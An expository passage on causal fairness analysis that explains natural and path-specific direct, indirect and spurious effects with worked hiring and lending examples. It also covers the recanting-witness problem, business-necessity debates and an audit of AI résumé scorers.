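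Suppose the table for medicine and computer science had the same numbers, but its columns were "low interview grade" and "high interview grade", and the interviewers gave most women low grades because they were women. The formula would still count 12 points as explained and 10 as unexplained, but all 22 would be the result of discrimination. If the attribute were religion and the columns were the regions where applicants grew up, the same 12 points would be spurious, like the gap at the lender with two regions.

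All three tables contain the same numbers, so no statistical test can determine which one describes the university. The analyst has to know how applicants ended up in each column to choose the right controls. To calculate direct and indirect effects, the causal counterparts of the two components, the analyst must first state assumptions about this process in a graph.

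## Direct and indirect effects

An attribute's direct effect on a decision bypasses the mediators in the graph, and its indirect effect passes through them. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates the difference with a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis. Pregnancy also makes thrombosis more likely, so by preventing pregnancy the pill indirectly lowers the risk. The total effect depends on how many women would otherwise have become pregnant, which varies with marital status and other circumstances. The direct effect is biological, so researchers can more safely assume it is the same in another country.

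An applicant's sex may affect hiring indirectly, through their qualifications. Pearl quotes a US appeals court, which asked in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996) whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of another race or sex "and everything else had been the same". Pearl takes this as a rough definition of the direct effect, and adds that such disputes are not about how sex affects qualifications or how qualifications affect hiring. Pearl's description is right for disparate treatment, but indirect effects also matter in court, as in *Griggs*, which was about how a diploma requirement affected Black workers' chances.

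### Controlled and natural effects

"Everything else the same" can mean two things. An analyst can fix the mediator at one value for everyone, for example by imagining that all applicants have a certain qualification. The gap that remains is the controlled direct effect:

CDE(m) = P(e+|do(c+, m)) - P(e+|do(c-, m))

Alternatively, the analyst can leave each person with the mediator value they would have had under c-, and change only the attribute value that acts directly on the decision. This gives the natural direct effect. Robins and Greenland (1992) studied it as the "pure direct effect" in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, and Pearl renamed it.

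The natural and controlled direct effects can differ even for one person. Pearl imagines a drug that works only when taken with aspirin and that gives a patient headaches, for which he takes aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on him is zero, because he would take no aspirin without the drug. Its controlled direct effect is zero if the analyst fixes his aspirin dose at zero, but positive if the analyst fixes it at the usual dose.

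To write the natural effects compactly, let R(a, b) be the favourable-decision rate if the attribute acted directly on the decision as a, while everyone's mediators were what they would be under b. R(c+, c-), for example, is the rate if an employer treated everyone as a member of the comparison group but everyone had the qualifications they would have as a member of the protected group. Then:

- Total effect: TE = R(c+, c+) - R(c-, c-)
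- Natural direct effect: NDE = R(c+, c-) - R(c-, c-)
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = R(c-, c+) - R(c-, c-)

There is no controlled indirect effect, because fixing the mediator blocks the indirect path, but no value of the mediator blocks the direct arrow. A change of policy can sometimes block the direct arrow. For example, if the law stopped employers from asking about an applicant's gender, and they had no other clue to it, any remaining gap in hiring between men and women would be an indirect effect. Pearl suggests that a policymaker could use the natural indirect effect to predict this gap from data collected before the ban.

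### A worked example

Suppose that 80% of an employer's applicants from the comparison group have a qualification, compared with 40% of those from the protected group. The employer hires them at these rates:

| | With the qualification | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 70% | 30% |
| Protected group | 60% | 30% |

The overall hiring rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% for the comparison group and 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30% = 42% for the protected group. We assume for now that no two variables share a common cause, so RD and TE are both 20 points. The controlled direct effect is 10 points with the qualification and zero without it.

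For the natural effects, the analyst combines one group's hiring rates with the other group's qualifications:

| | Qualifications as under c- | Qualifications as under c+ |
|---|---|---|
| Employer treats everyone as c- | 42% | 54% |
| Employer treats everyone as c+ | 46% | 62% |

The 46% is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30%, so the natural direct effect is 46 - 42 = 4 points. This is also the average of the two controlled direct effects, 10 points and zero, weighted by the shares of people who would and would not have the qualification under c-. The 54% is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30%, so the natural indirect effect is 54 - 42 = 12 points.

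These add up to 16 points, but the total effect is 20 because group and qualification interact. The qualification raises the chance of being hired by 40 points in the comparison group but only 30 in the protected group. Changing C from c- to c+ would give the qualification to another 40% of people, and the employer would hire a further 10% of them if it also treated them as c+. This adds the remaining 4 points, which neither change produces alone.

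Pearl's exact identity replaces the natural indirect effect with the reverse one, which is the effect of starting at c+ and changing only the qualifications back to what they would be under c-:

TE = NDE - reverse NIE = 4 - (46 - 62) = 4 - (-16) = 20

Pearl concedes that the relationship looks strange. But in a linear model where the qualification has the same effect on the outcome in both groups, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect, so the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect.

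### Choosing the order

The subtraction amounts to changing one thing at a time. To get from 42% to 62%, an analyst can change the employer's treatment first and the qualifications second, which gives a direct effect of 4 points and an indirect effect of 16. These are the unexplained and explained components of the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder formula when the comparison group's rates are the standard. Changing the qualifications first gives a direct effect of 8 points and an indirect effect of 12.

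*Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) calls an effect "pure" if it leaves out the interaction and "total" if it includes it. A pure direct effect must go with a total indirect effect, or a total direct effect with a pure indirect effect. Many papers drop these adjectives, so the same names can refer to different numbers. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, include the interaction in the natural indirect effect. Shingaki and Kuroki (2024), in *New Proportion Measures of Discrimination Based on Natural Direct and Indirect Effects*, include it in the natural direct effect. For this employer, their definitions give:

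| Definition | Natural direct effect | Natural indirect effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Andrews and Didelez | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Shingaki and Kuroki | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The 4 points are how much the protected group's hiring rate would rise if its members kept their present qualifications but the employer treated them like the comparison group. This is closest to the question in *Carson* and to what a present applicant could complain about. The 8 points are the gap that would remain if a training programme gave the protected group the same qualifications as the comparison group and the employer changed nothing. The direct effect would double because this employer discriminates only against people who have the qualification, and the protected group would have twice as many of them. Someone planning the programme should know about the 8 points, although a court might consider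 only the 4.

### Common causes of the mediator and the decision

The rates of 46% and 54% describe situations that nobody has observed. To calculate them, the analyst assumed that the protected group, if treated like the comparison group, would be hired at the comparison group's rates for people with the same qualifications. Several conditions have to hold for this to be right:

- C has no hidden common cause with the mediator or the decision.
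- The mediator and the decision have no hidden common cause.
- C does not affect any common cause of the mediator and the decision, even a recorded one.
- How the decision would turn out under one value of C is unrelated to what the mediator would be under the other, after adjustment for recorded common causes.

Both groups must also include people at each relevant value of the mediator. If every applicant from the comparison group had the qualification, the data would not show how the employer would treat applicants from that group who lacked it. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) says that researchers pay too little attention to this requirement when they study mediated effects.

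A hidden common cause of the mediator and the decision can create the appearance of a direct effect where there is none. Suppose that half the people in each group have an ability that no record shows, but that an employer can detect at interview. The employer hires 60% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't, and ignores both group and qualification. In the comparison group, everyone with the ability earns the qualification, and so do 60% of the others. The protected group faces more obstacles, so only 80% of those with the ability earn it, and none of the others. For 100 people in each group:

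| | Comparison group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 80 | 40 |
| Hired, if qualified | 36 (45%) | 24 (60%) |
| Not qualified | 20 | 60 |
| Hired, if not qualified | 4 (20%) | 16 (27%) |
| All hired | 40 | 40 |

The natural direct effect is zero, but an analyst without information on ability would estimate it at -10 points, as if the employer favoured the protected group. The analyst would calculate R(c+, c-) as 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 20% = 30%, then subtract the 40% of the protected group that the employer hires. Qualified members of that group do better only because they needed the ability to become qualified. Robins and Greenland warned that adjusting for the mediator, then the most common way to estimate direct effects, can give biased results, and that randomising the exposure is not enough to separate direct from indirect effects.

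Recording the common cause solves the problem only if C does not affect it. Suppose group membership affects which school people attend, and the school affects both their qualifications and how well they interview. To find R(c+, c-), the analyst would need to know how well people would interview if they had attended the school they would attend under c+, but had the qualifications they would have earned at the school they would attend under c-. Nobody attends both schools, so the analyst could not learn this even from perfect school records.

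Direct and indirect effects can be identified with extra assumptions about school quality. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) shows that it is enough to assume that the school quality a person would get under one value of C is unrelated to what they would get under the other. If school quality is measured on a continuous scale, assuming that people would keep the same rank under both values is also enough. The two assumptions lead to different formulas, and the data cannot show which, if either, is right. An analyst can avoid the choice by treating school quality as a second mediator and calculating the effect that passes through school quality, qualification, or both. This answers a different question, because the indirect effect then includes the school's influence on interviews.

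### Two values of the attribute at once

The last condition is the cross-world assumption. In the hiring example, it requires that whether someone would get the job as a member of the comparison group, with a given qualification, is independent of whether they would have earned that qualification as a member of the protected group. Nobody can observe both facts about the same person. Robins and Richardson explain that to observe both, an experimenter would have to set the attribute to one value, record the mediator, return the person to their original state and then set the attribute to the other value. An experiment that only assigns people values of C and M cannot check the assumption.

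The cross-world independence assumption can fail even if there are no ordinary confounders. Andrews and Didelez imagine a study of how knee-replacement surgery affects quality of life, with walking speed as the mediator. A gene slows people's walking if they keep their natural knees, but has no effect on artificial ones. It also worsens surgical scars, which affects quality of life. Among patients who have had surgery, the gene therefore affects quality of life but not walking speed, and among the rest it affects quality of life only through walking speed, so it doesn't confound the relationship between them in either group. But the gene affects both how fast people would walk without surgery and what their quality of life would be with it, so these two are not independent.

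Assertiveness could play the same role in hiring if teachers marked down assertive girls but not assertive boys, and interviewers rewarded assertive men but not assertive women. An analyst comparing men with men and women with women would see no sign of a confounder.

Andrews and Didelez simulated their example with many combinations of values they considered plausible. When quality of life had only two values, good and bad, the usual formula was wrong by at most about 4 percentage points. An error of that size can still be most of the effect. In one case, the true natural direct effect was -5.5 percentage points and the formula gave -1.7.

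Without the cross-world assumption, the data can only narrow the natural direct effect to a range. For the employer with the 20-point gap, Robins and Richardson's formula gives a range from -32 to 28 points, even if the other conditions hold and the sample is unlimited. To see why, take 100 people, of whom 40 would have the qualification under c- and 60 would not. If the employer treated them all as c+, it would hire 70 of them if everyone had the qualification and 30 if nobody did, but the data do not show which 70 or which 30. These are the extremes:

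- The 70 include all 40 of the qualified people, and the 30 all come from the other 60. The employer hires 40 + 30 = 70 people.
- The 70 include only 10 of the qualified people, and the 30 are all among the 40 who are qualified, so none of the other 60 get the job. The employer hires 10 people.

Subtracting the 42 people whom the employer would hire under c- gives extremes of 28 and -32. The lower extreme is implausible because it requires at least 20 people whom the employer would hire only if they lacked the qualification. If having the qualification never prevents anyone from being hired, the range shrinks to between -12 and 28 points, so the direction of the effect is still uncertain.

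Robins and Greenland showed that the natural effects can be calculated without the cross-world assumption if the other conditions hold and, for each person, the attribute's direct effect is the same at every value of the mediator. This employer's data rule out a constant direct effect, since the controlled direct effect is 10 points with the qualification and zero without it.

Another way is to divide the attribute into parts. Pearl defended natural effects with examples like a nicotine-free cigarette, which Robins and Richardson analyse in detail. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the rest of the smoke causes them only in other ways. The heart-attack rate among people smoking nicotine-free cigarettes would then equal the rate smokers would have with the blood pressure of non-smokers. This rate corresponds to R(c+, c-), and a trial of nicotine-free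 cigarettes could measure it.

In hiring, the corresponding division is between the attribute an employer sees and the attribute that shaped the applicant's life. If an employer learns applicants' sex only from their names, a researcher could put men's names on women's applications and count the job offers. This experiment would measure the mixed rate directly and show whether the formula predicted it correctly. It would not work if the employer also met the applicants. Robins and Richardson note that looking for such an intervention can help researchers recognise when the one they need is "quite a stretch".

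### Adding the spurious part

Direct and indirect effects account for the whole risk difference only if the attribute and the decision have no common cause. Zhang and Bareinboim divide the risk difference into three parts, including a spurious one. Their formula describes the effects on actual members of one group, here the protected group. Let R(a, b|c-) be the favourable-decision rate for those people if the attribute acted directly as a and their mediators were as under b. The parts are:

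- Direct effect: R(c+, c-|c-) - P(e+|c-)
- Reverse indirect effect: R(c+, c-|c-) - R(c+, c+|c-)
- Spurious effect: R(c+, c+|c-) - P(e+|c+)

and the formula is

RD = direct effect - reverse indirect effect - spurious effect

To prove it, substitute the definitions:

[R(c+, c-|c-) - P(e+|c-)] - [R(c+, c-|c-) - R(c+, c+|c-)] - [R(c+, c+|c-) - P(e+|c+)]

R(c+, c-|c-) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does R(c+, c+|c-). Both terms cancel, so the sum telescopes to P(e+|c+) - P(e+|c-), which is RD.

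Suppose the attribute in the hiring example is religion, and the employer has offices in the north and south of a country. As with the lender described earlier, 80% of the protected group and 20% of the comparison group live in the north. The employer's hiring rates in the north are the ones given above, and every rate is 10 points higher in the south. Region does not affect who has the qualification. The formula then moves from one group's rate to the other's in three steps:

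| | Hiring rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Protected group as it is | 44% | |
| The same people, if the employer treated them as c+ | 48% | 4 points, direct |
| The same people, if they also had the qualifications they would have under c+ | 64% | 16 points, indirect |
| Comparison group as it is | 70% | 6 points, spurious |

In the formula, the reverse indirect effect is -16 and the spurious effect is -6, so the risk difference is 4 - (-16) - (-6) = 26 points. The last step replaces the members of the protected group with members of the comparison group, more of whom live in the south.

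Only the two end rates, 44% and 70%, come directly from the data. The parts add up to RD whatever the causes of the gap, because the middle rates cancel in the sum. An error in a middle rate makes one part too large and the next too small by the same amount, so a correct total is no evidence that an analyst has calculated the parts correctly.

Shingaki and Kuroki define the spurious effect as RD minus TE, which is also 6 points here, but their definition and Zhang and Bareinboim's can give different results. TE is an average over the whole population, whereas Zhang and Bareinboim's formula uses the total effect on the protected group alone. If religion affected hiring more in the north, where most of the protected group lives, the formula would give a larger effect of religion and a smaller spurious effect than Shingaki and Kuroki's definition.

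Focusing on the protected group can also reveal discrimination that a population average hides. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a startup that favours men among applicants under 40 and women among older ones, so that the natural direct effect of gender is zero. But the female applicants are younger on average, and the direct effect on them is 3.6 points.

### The standard fairness model

To calculate the middle rates, Zhang and Bareinboim use a graph called the standard fairness model. It sorts all the variables into four blocks:

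- C, the protected attribute
- Z, the confounders, which C does not affect
- M, the mediators, which C may affect
- E, the decision

Arrows run from C to M and E, from Z to M and E, and from M to E. Z may also affect C or, in Plečko and Bareinboim's version, share a hidden cause with it. Otherwise the model assumes that the blocks have no hidden common causes. Under these assumptions, the direct effect is

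Σ [P(e+|c+, m, z) - P(e+|c-, m, z)] × P(m|c-, z) × P(z|c-)

summed over all combinations of mediators and confounders. The analyst compares people who have the same mediators and confounders but belong to different groups, then weights the gaps by how common each combination is in the protected group. If there are no confounders, this is the formula for the natural direct effect.

The standard model also relies on the cross-world assumption, although the diagram doesn't show it. Zhang and Bareinboim treat the outside influences on each block as independent of those on the others. A trait like assertiveness in the example above would violate this independence because it would be an outside influence on both qualifications and hiring.

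The model's main advantage is that analysts need not draw every arrow. For the COMPAS software used in Florida, Plečko and Bareinboim put age and sex in Z, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge in M. They need not decide whether juvenile offences affect prior offences or how either affects the charge. Researchers have since applied the model beyond courts and hiring. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) adopts it for text that AI models write, and *Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (2026) uses it for pupils' results. In the ADHD study, the spurious part would include any difference that arises because family background affects both diagnosis and results.

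Sorting variables into blocks still requires causal judgement, which is not always easy. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder, but it is a mediator in Zhang, Wu and Wu's loan graph, so the same disparity would be counted as spurious in one analysis and indirect in the other. Even if everyone agreed that zip code was a mediator, it would be in the same block as income, and the formula would give a single indirect effect for both.

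## Effects along chosen paths: redlining and justified attributes

A single indirect effect is of little use to a court that accepts a lender's use of income but not its use of zip codes. Suppose a bank's approval rate for any type of applicant is the sum of these parts:

- 10 points for everyone
- 10 more for white applicants
- 20 more for applicants from a good zip code
- 40 more for applicants with a high income

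Among white applicants, 80% live in a good zip code and 60% have a high income. Among Black applicants, both figures are 40%. The approval rate is therefore 10 + 10 + 16 + 24 = 60% for white applicants and 10 + 8 + 16 = 34% for Black applicants, a risk difference of 26 points. The direct effect is 10 points and the indirect effect is 16 points.

A bank would also have an indirect effect of 16 points if it ignored zip codes and gave 80 points for a high income, or if it ignored income and gave 40 points for a good zip code. Many people would excuse relying on income but condemn relying on zip codes.

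### Switching the attribute along some paths only

A path-specific effect is the change in the favourable-decision rate when the protected attribute switches from c- to c+ along a chosen set of paths but stays at c- along all the others. Zhang and colleagues call the set π and define the effect as

SE(π) = P(e+|do(c+|π)) - P(e+|do(c-))

The effect along π is the natural direct effect if π contains only the arrow from C to E, and the total effect if π contains every causal path. When C has no parents, the total effect equals the risk difference.

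Before calculating anything, the analyst lists the redlining attributes, which are mediators whose use in the decision nobody can justify. Direct discrimination is then the effect along C → E, and indirect discrimination is the effect along all paths that include at least one redlining attribute. Any other path is explained, because it passes only through explanatory attributes such as income. For the bank with the 26-point gap, the effects are:

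| Path | Effect | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| race → loan | 10 points | direct discrimination |
| race → zip code → loan | 20 × (80% - 40%) = 8 points | indirect discrimination |
| race → income → loan | 40 × (60% - 40%) = 8 points | explained |

The effect through zip code is 8 percentage points. Black applicants' approval rate would rise by this much if they lived where white applicants live but kept their own incomes, and the bank still treated them as Black.

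### The calculation

The calculation uses the same factors as the proof that RD equals TE, one for each variable given its parents. The difference is that C can now take both values in the same formula:

1. Write out the product of the factors for every variable except C.
2. Find the variables with an arrow coming directly from C. Here they are zip code, income and the loan.
3. In the factors for these variables, use c+ if the arrow from C begins a path in π, and c- if it does not.
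4. Add up the products over all values of the mediators.

For the path through zip code, with z for zip code and i for income, this gives

P(e+|do(c+|π)) = Σ P(z|c+) × P(i|c-) × P(e+|c-, z, i)

The bank would approve 10 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.4 × 40 = 42% of applicants, which is 8 points more than 34%.

The method can also handle rankings, such as a shortlist of job candidates. In *On Discrimination Discovery and Removal in Ranked Data using Causal Graph*, Wu, Zhang and Wu (2018) convert each candidate's position into a score, so that the difference between two candidates' scores represents the log-odds that one ranks above the other. They then calculate path-specific effects on the average score instead of on an approval rate.

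The effects in the table add up to 26 points only because the bank's rule is additive. Suppose another bank gives 10 points for a good zip code and a further 10 to white applicants who live in one, with the same rule for income. Treating its Black applicants as white would raise their approval rate by 4 points, since 40% of them live in good zip codes. Giving them white applicants' zip codes while still treating them as Black would also raise it by 4 points. Doing both would raise it by 12 points.

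Zhang and colleagues note that the direct and indirect effects may not add up to their combined effect, but they compare each effect separately with a threshold, such as 5 points. This second bank would pass both tests, even though race and zip code together put its Black applicants at a 12-point disadvantage. An auditor should therefore calculate the combined effect as well.

### The recanting witness

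Some path-specific effects cannot be calculated at all. Suppose that income affects where people live, so that the loan graph has these paths:

- race → loan
- race → zip code → loan
- race → income → zip code → loan
- race → income → loan

The middle two paths include zip code, so they count as indirect discrimination. To measure their effect, an analyst has to give each person two incomes at once. The income they would have as white is used to work out where they would live, and the income they would have as Black is used when the bank reads their application.

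Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable in this position a recanting witness, because it tells one story along one path and a different story along another. A variable W is a recanting witness for a set of paths π if:

- a path in π runs from C to W
- a path in π continues from W to E
- another path runs from W to E that is not part of π

They prove that if such a variable exists, even data from every possible experiment on the variables would not determine the effect. If none exists, and no two variables share a hidden cause, the effect can be calculated.

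The proof constructs two models that agree on every experiment but disagree about the effect. Their example can be adapted to lending. Suppose two-thirds of people would have a high income if they were white, and one-third if they were Black. People with high incomes live in good zip codes, everyone else lives elsewhere, and the bank approves anyone who has a high income or a good zip code. Black applicants' approval rate is then one-third. The data fit both of these descriptions of the population:

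| | High income either way | High income only if white | High income only if Black | Low income either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Population 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

If people kept the incomes they would have as Black but moved to the zip codes where they would live on their incomes as white, the bank would approve two-thirds of them in population 1, so the effect through zip code would be 33 points. In population 2, it would approve everyone, because each person would have either the income or the address needed for approval, and the effect would be 67 points.

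No experiment could distinguish these populations, because nobody can observe the same person's income both as a Black person and as a white person. An analyst could rule out population 2 by assuming that being white never lowers anyone's income, but the data cannot test that assumption. The example of the school that affected both qualifications and interviews had the same problem and the same kind of solution.

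Avin and colleagues note that the calculation is still possible in linear models, even with a witness. At the bank with the additive rule, the points for a good zip code do not depend on income, so an analyst needs only the share of people who would live in a good zip code and never has to combine two incomes for one person.

The choice of paths can also determine whether an effect can be calculated. Avin and colleagues discuss AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. A researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only as many antibiotics as they would without AZT. This question can't be answered in their model, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because headaches affect survival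 only through painkillers.

When a recanting witness makes indirect discrimination impossible to measure, Zhang and colleagues recommend removing the discrimination anyway. Their algorithm deletes arrows into the decision until no path from the witness reaches the decision through a redlining attribute. In the loan graph, it would delete the arrow from zip code to the loan, so zip code could no longer influence lending. In a larger graph, the algorithm could remove too much. If zip code affected credit history and the bank considered credit history, it would also delete the arrow from credit history to the loan, which would remove even the influence of credit history that had nothing to do with zip code.

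### The original experiments

In a 2016 paper that appeared at a conference in 2017, Zhang and colleagues tried their method on two census data sets. They specified that variables such as sex and age came before education and marital status, which in turn came before all other variables. They then used software to infer most of each graph from statistical patterns. To keep the computation manageable, they reduced each variable in the first data set to two values. For both data sets, the protected attribute was sex, the only redlining attribute was marital status and the threshold was 5 points.

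| | Adult (US) | Dutch census of 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 65,123 | 60,421 |
| Favourable outcome | high income | high-status occupation |
| Direct effect | 2.5 points | 22.0 points |
| Indirect effect through marital status | 17.5 points | 0.1 points |

By their criterion, the American data contained indirect but not direct discrimination against women, and the Dutch data contained direct but not indirect discrimination. The contrast shows how much a single risk difference can leave out, but the findings are weak evidence of discrimination. No single employer made these "decisions", and other researchers have obtained very different estimates from the Adult data. The findings also depend heavily on how the attributes were classified. Because marital status was the only redlining attribute, any effect of sex that ran through education or occupation without passing through marital status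 counted as explained, though Zhang and colleagues did not argue that such effects were justified.

### Removing the unwanted effects

Zhang and colleagues also wanted to produce data on which a company could safely train a model. Their algorithm changes only the probabilities of the decision given its parents. It looks for the smallest change that brings the direct and indirect effects down to the threshold, then generates a new data set from the altered model. The size of the change is measured by squared differences in the probabilities of all combinations of values.

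They compared this with three older methods on the Adult data. One, by Feldman and colleagues, alters the other attributes until nobody could use them to predict a person's sex. The other two come from the work on conditional discrimination by Žliobaitė and colleagues. "Massaging" changes some of the recorded decisions, and "preferential sampling" changes how often certain records appear. After each method had altered the training data, Zhang and colleagues trained a standard classifier, a support vector machine, and measured the effects in its predictions for other people. The results, in percentage points, were:

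| Method | Direct, training data | Indirect, training data | Direct, predictions | Indirect, predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.3 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Feldman and colleagues | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 16.7 |
| Massaging | -14.2 | 28.8 | -12.4 | 27.1 |
| Preferential sampling | -14.2 | 17.4 | -5.1 | 19.2 |

Feldman's method removed the indirect effect from the training data, but almost all of it returned in the predictions. A decision tree, another common type of classifier, gave nearly the same result, 16.8 points. The effect probably returned because the classifier was trained on altered records and then applied to unaltered ones, in which marital status still varied with sex. A company that also altered the records of new applicants might do better. Changing the decision rule avoids this problem because the classifier learns the changed rule.

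Massaging and preferential sampling failed even on the training data. They produced a direct effect in favour of women, which only partly offset the indirect effect against them.

The new method stops as soon as an effect reaches the threshold, so it left 4.9 points of indirect effect in the Adult data and 5.0 points of direct effect in the Dutch data. Zhang and colleagues describe these data sets as free of discrimination, which is true only if an effect of 5 points is acceptable.

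### From redlining lists to business necessity

Later researchers have mostly specified a business-necessity set instead of a list of redlining attributes. The set contains the variables or paths that a decision-maker may use despite their unequal effects, and everything outside it counts as discriminatory. A mediator that nobody has considered is therefore presumed discriminatory, whereas the redlining approach treats it as explained. The business-necessity default is closer to the law, which requires a defendant to justify a practice once the claimant has shown that it puts a group at a disadvantage.

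Plečko and Bareinboim's procedure, the Fairness Cookbook, takes the set as an input. It always tests the direct effect, as evidence of disparate treatment. It tests the indirect and spurious effects, as evidence of disparate impact, only if they are outside the set. In one example, male US government employees earned about $14,000 a year more than their female colleagues. The direct effect was about $10,000 and the indirect effect about $5,100. The analyst excused differences connected with age, race and nationality but not the indirect effect, and so found evidence of both kinds of discrimination. But the indirect effect combined family status, education and type of work, so someone who accepted only education as a reason for higher pay would not know how much of the $5,100 to excuse.

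Treating a path as justified also leaves open how large its effect may be. A lender that may consider income could still give it far more weight than its effect on repayment supports. Plečko and Bareinboim, in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, propose that the effect of the protected attribute on a prediction along a justified path should equal its effect on the real outcome along the same path. If differences in income account for an 8-point gap in repayment, they should also account for an 8-point gap in predicted repayment.

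They illustrate this with COMPAS, imagining a court that permits predictions to reflect differences in age and sex but not the direct or indirect effects of race. These were the estimated contributions to the gap between non-white and white people:

| | Actual reoffending | COMPAS predictions | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | -0.1 points | 6.0 points | no |
| Indirect effect | 5.1 points | 7.7 points | no |
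| Spurious effect | 3.2 points | 3.8 points | yes |

COMPAS fails on the direct and indirect effects, which should be zero, but passes on the spurious effect, because 3.8 is not significantly different from 3.2. It might have failed on the indirect effect even if the court had permitted that effect, since 7.7 points is well above 5.1.

Matching the real outcome is a sensible limit if the outcome is something like loan repayment. It is less convincing for reoffending, because a prediction that matches biased re-arrest records will reproduce their bias and still pass this test.

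A yes-or-no decision can also magnify a justified difference. Suppose an income gap gives everyone in one group a 52% chance of repaying and everyone in the other a 48% chance. A lender with a cut-off at 50% would approve everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. *Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes two standards for such cases. Weak business necessity permits the difference in scores but not the extra difference that the cut-off creates, while strong business necessity permits both.

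### Mixed paths and AI screening

Researchers still disagree about paths that include both a redlining attribute and a justified one, such as race → income → zip code → loan. Zhang and colleagues count this path as discrimination because it includes zip code, a redlining attribute. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, instead permits any path that includes a variable in the business-necessity set, so this path would be acceptable if that set contained only income.

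This rule makes the recanting witness easier to avoid. If income is permitted, every path through it is also permitted, so income never has to take two values at once. The paper shows that the effects can be calculated whenever the set contains, for each variable in it, all of that variable's direct causes that the protected attribute affects. A set containing zip code but not income would not meet this condition.

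The rule of Zhang and colleagues nevertheless fits British law better. The claimants in *Essop* did not have to explain the gap in pass rates. By the same reasoning, a lender that scores zip codes should have to justify doing so, even if Black applicants live in low-scoring areas only because they earn less. Permitting every path that includes income would remove that requirement.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, audited AI models that score job applications. They treated education and experience as business necessities, and names and addresses as redlining attributes. Changing the qualifications first can give a different result from changing the names and addresses first, so they calculated the effects in both orders and averaged them. The two averaged parts, one for each kind of mediator, always add up to the indirect effect, but an average doesn't describe a single hypothetical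 change.

They created 60,884 artificial résumés based on US population statistics and asked models such as GPT-4o-mini, now old, to score them from 0 to 100. They tested four models on every combination of five occupations, three résumé formats and two protected attributes, sex and race, making 120 cases in all:

- In 53 cases, both qualifications and names or addresses had significant effects.
- In 6 cases, the only significant effect ran through qualifications.
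- In 6 cases, the only significant effect ran through names or addresses.

The 53 mixed cases are the best argument for dividing the indirect effect, because a single figure would have combined influences that Yu and colleagues consider legitimate with ones they do not.

More puzzlingly, the direct effect was significant in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumé neither stated the applicant's sex or race nor included a photograph. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred these attributes from details such as names and then used them. But in their own graph, an influence that passes through a name belongs to the redlining path. Before estimating the effects, they merged the categories of variables with many values, so part of this "direct" effect may be the influence of names that the merged categories failed to capture. The models may well have discriminated, but these estimates do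 not reliably separate the direct path from the redlining path.

### Who decides what is justified

No calculation can determine which list a mediator belongs on. Plečko and Bareinboim expect societal consensus and legal requirements to settle the business-necessity set, but they call their own choice in the COMPAS example arbitrary. In US employment law, a practice must be "job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes a long-running debate over what this means. On a broad reading, anything that raises profits is necessary, because it helps a firm avoid eventual bankruptcy. On a narrow reading, a policy is not necessary if a competitive firm could give it up at modest cost.

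Even a practice that meets the test can be unlawful if the claimant identifies an alternative that serves the employer's interests with less unequal results. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) discusses the argument that this rule undermines many defences based on AI models. Developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate but differ in how they treat each group, so it is hard to argue that the most unequal one was necessary.

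Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, are less optimistic. They measure how much a model's prediction error grows when its designer removes the effect along one path, and compare this increase with the reduction in the gap between groups. In their analysis, removing a causal effect almost always reduces accuracy. The two positions are compatible if the loss is often small, since models can be "about equally accurate" even if one is slightly worse. A court could use the comparison to reject a defence if removing the effect along a path would close much of the gap with little loss of accuracy. The court would still have to decide how much accuracy a firm can reasonably give up, and whether to excuse a proxy for race merely because it predicts well.

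The answer also depends on the place, the type of decision and the date. For example, the CFPB's new rule narrowed what US lenders have to justify from July 2026 onward, but the effect of race on the loan through zip code could be the same before and after.

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* recommends that subject experts choose the permitted paths and consider the affected groups. But its software leaves the choice to the user, and *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) says path-specific fairness lets institutions decide which paths are admissible. This is a serious weakness if the institution is under investigation. The bank with the 26-point gap could reduce its measured discrimination from 18 points to 10 by declaring zip codes a business necessity, without changing any loan decisions.

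It is safer for the analyst to report the effect through each mediator separately, where the graph allows it, and for a court or regulator to decide which effects are justified. For this bank, the analyst would report 10 points for the direct path, 8 for zip code and 8 for income. A judge who thought the bank had no good reason to give income so much weight could then see that more than 18 points were in dispute. Reporting the effects separately becomes harder as graphs grow, because the number of paths can increase much faster than the number of variables.

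## What is lost when the total effect is left whole

To divide a gap into parts, an analyst needs a causal graph, data on the mediators and assumptions that nobody can fully test. The risk difference needs only four counts. The case for doing the extra work rests on five premises:

- Effects in opposite directions can cancel, so a total of zero can hide discrimination.
- Different mechanisms can produce the same total.
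- Courts treat those mechanisms differently.
- Different mechanisms need different remedies.
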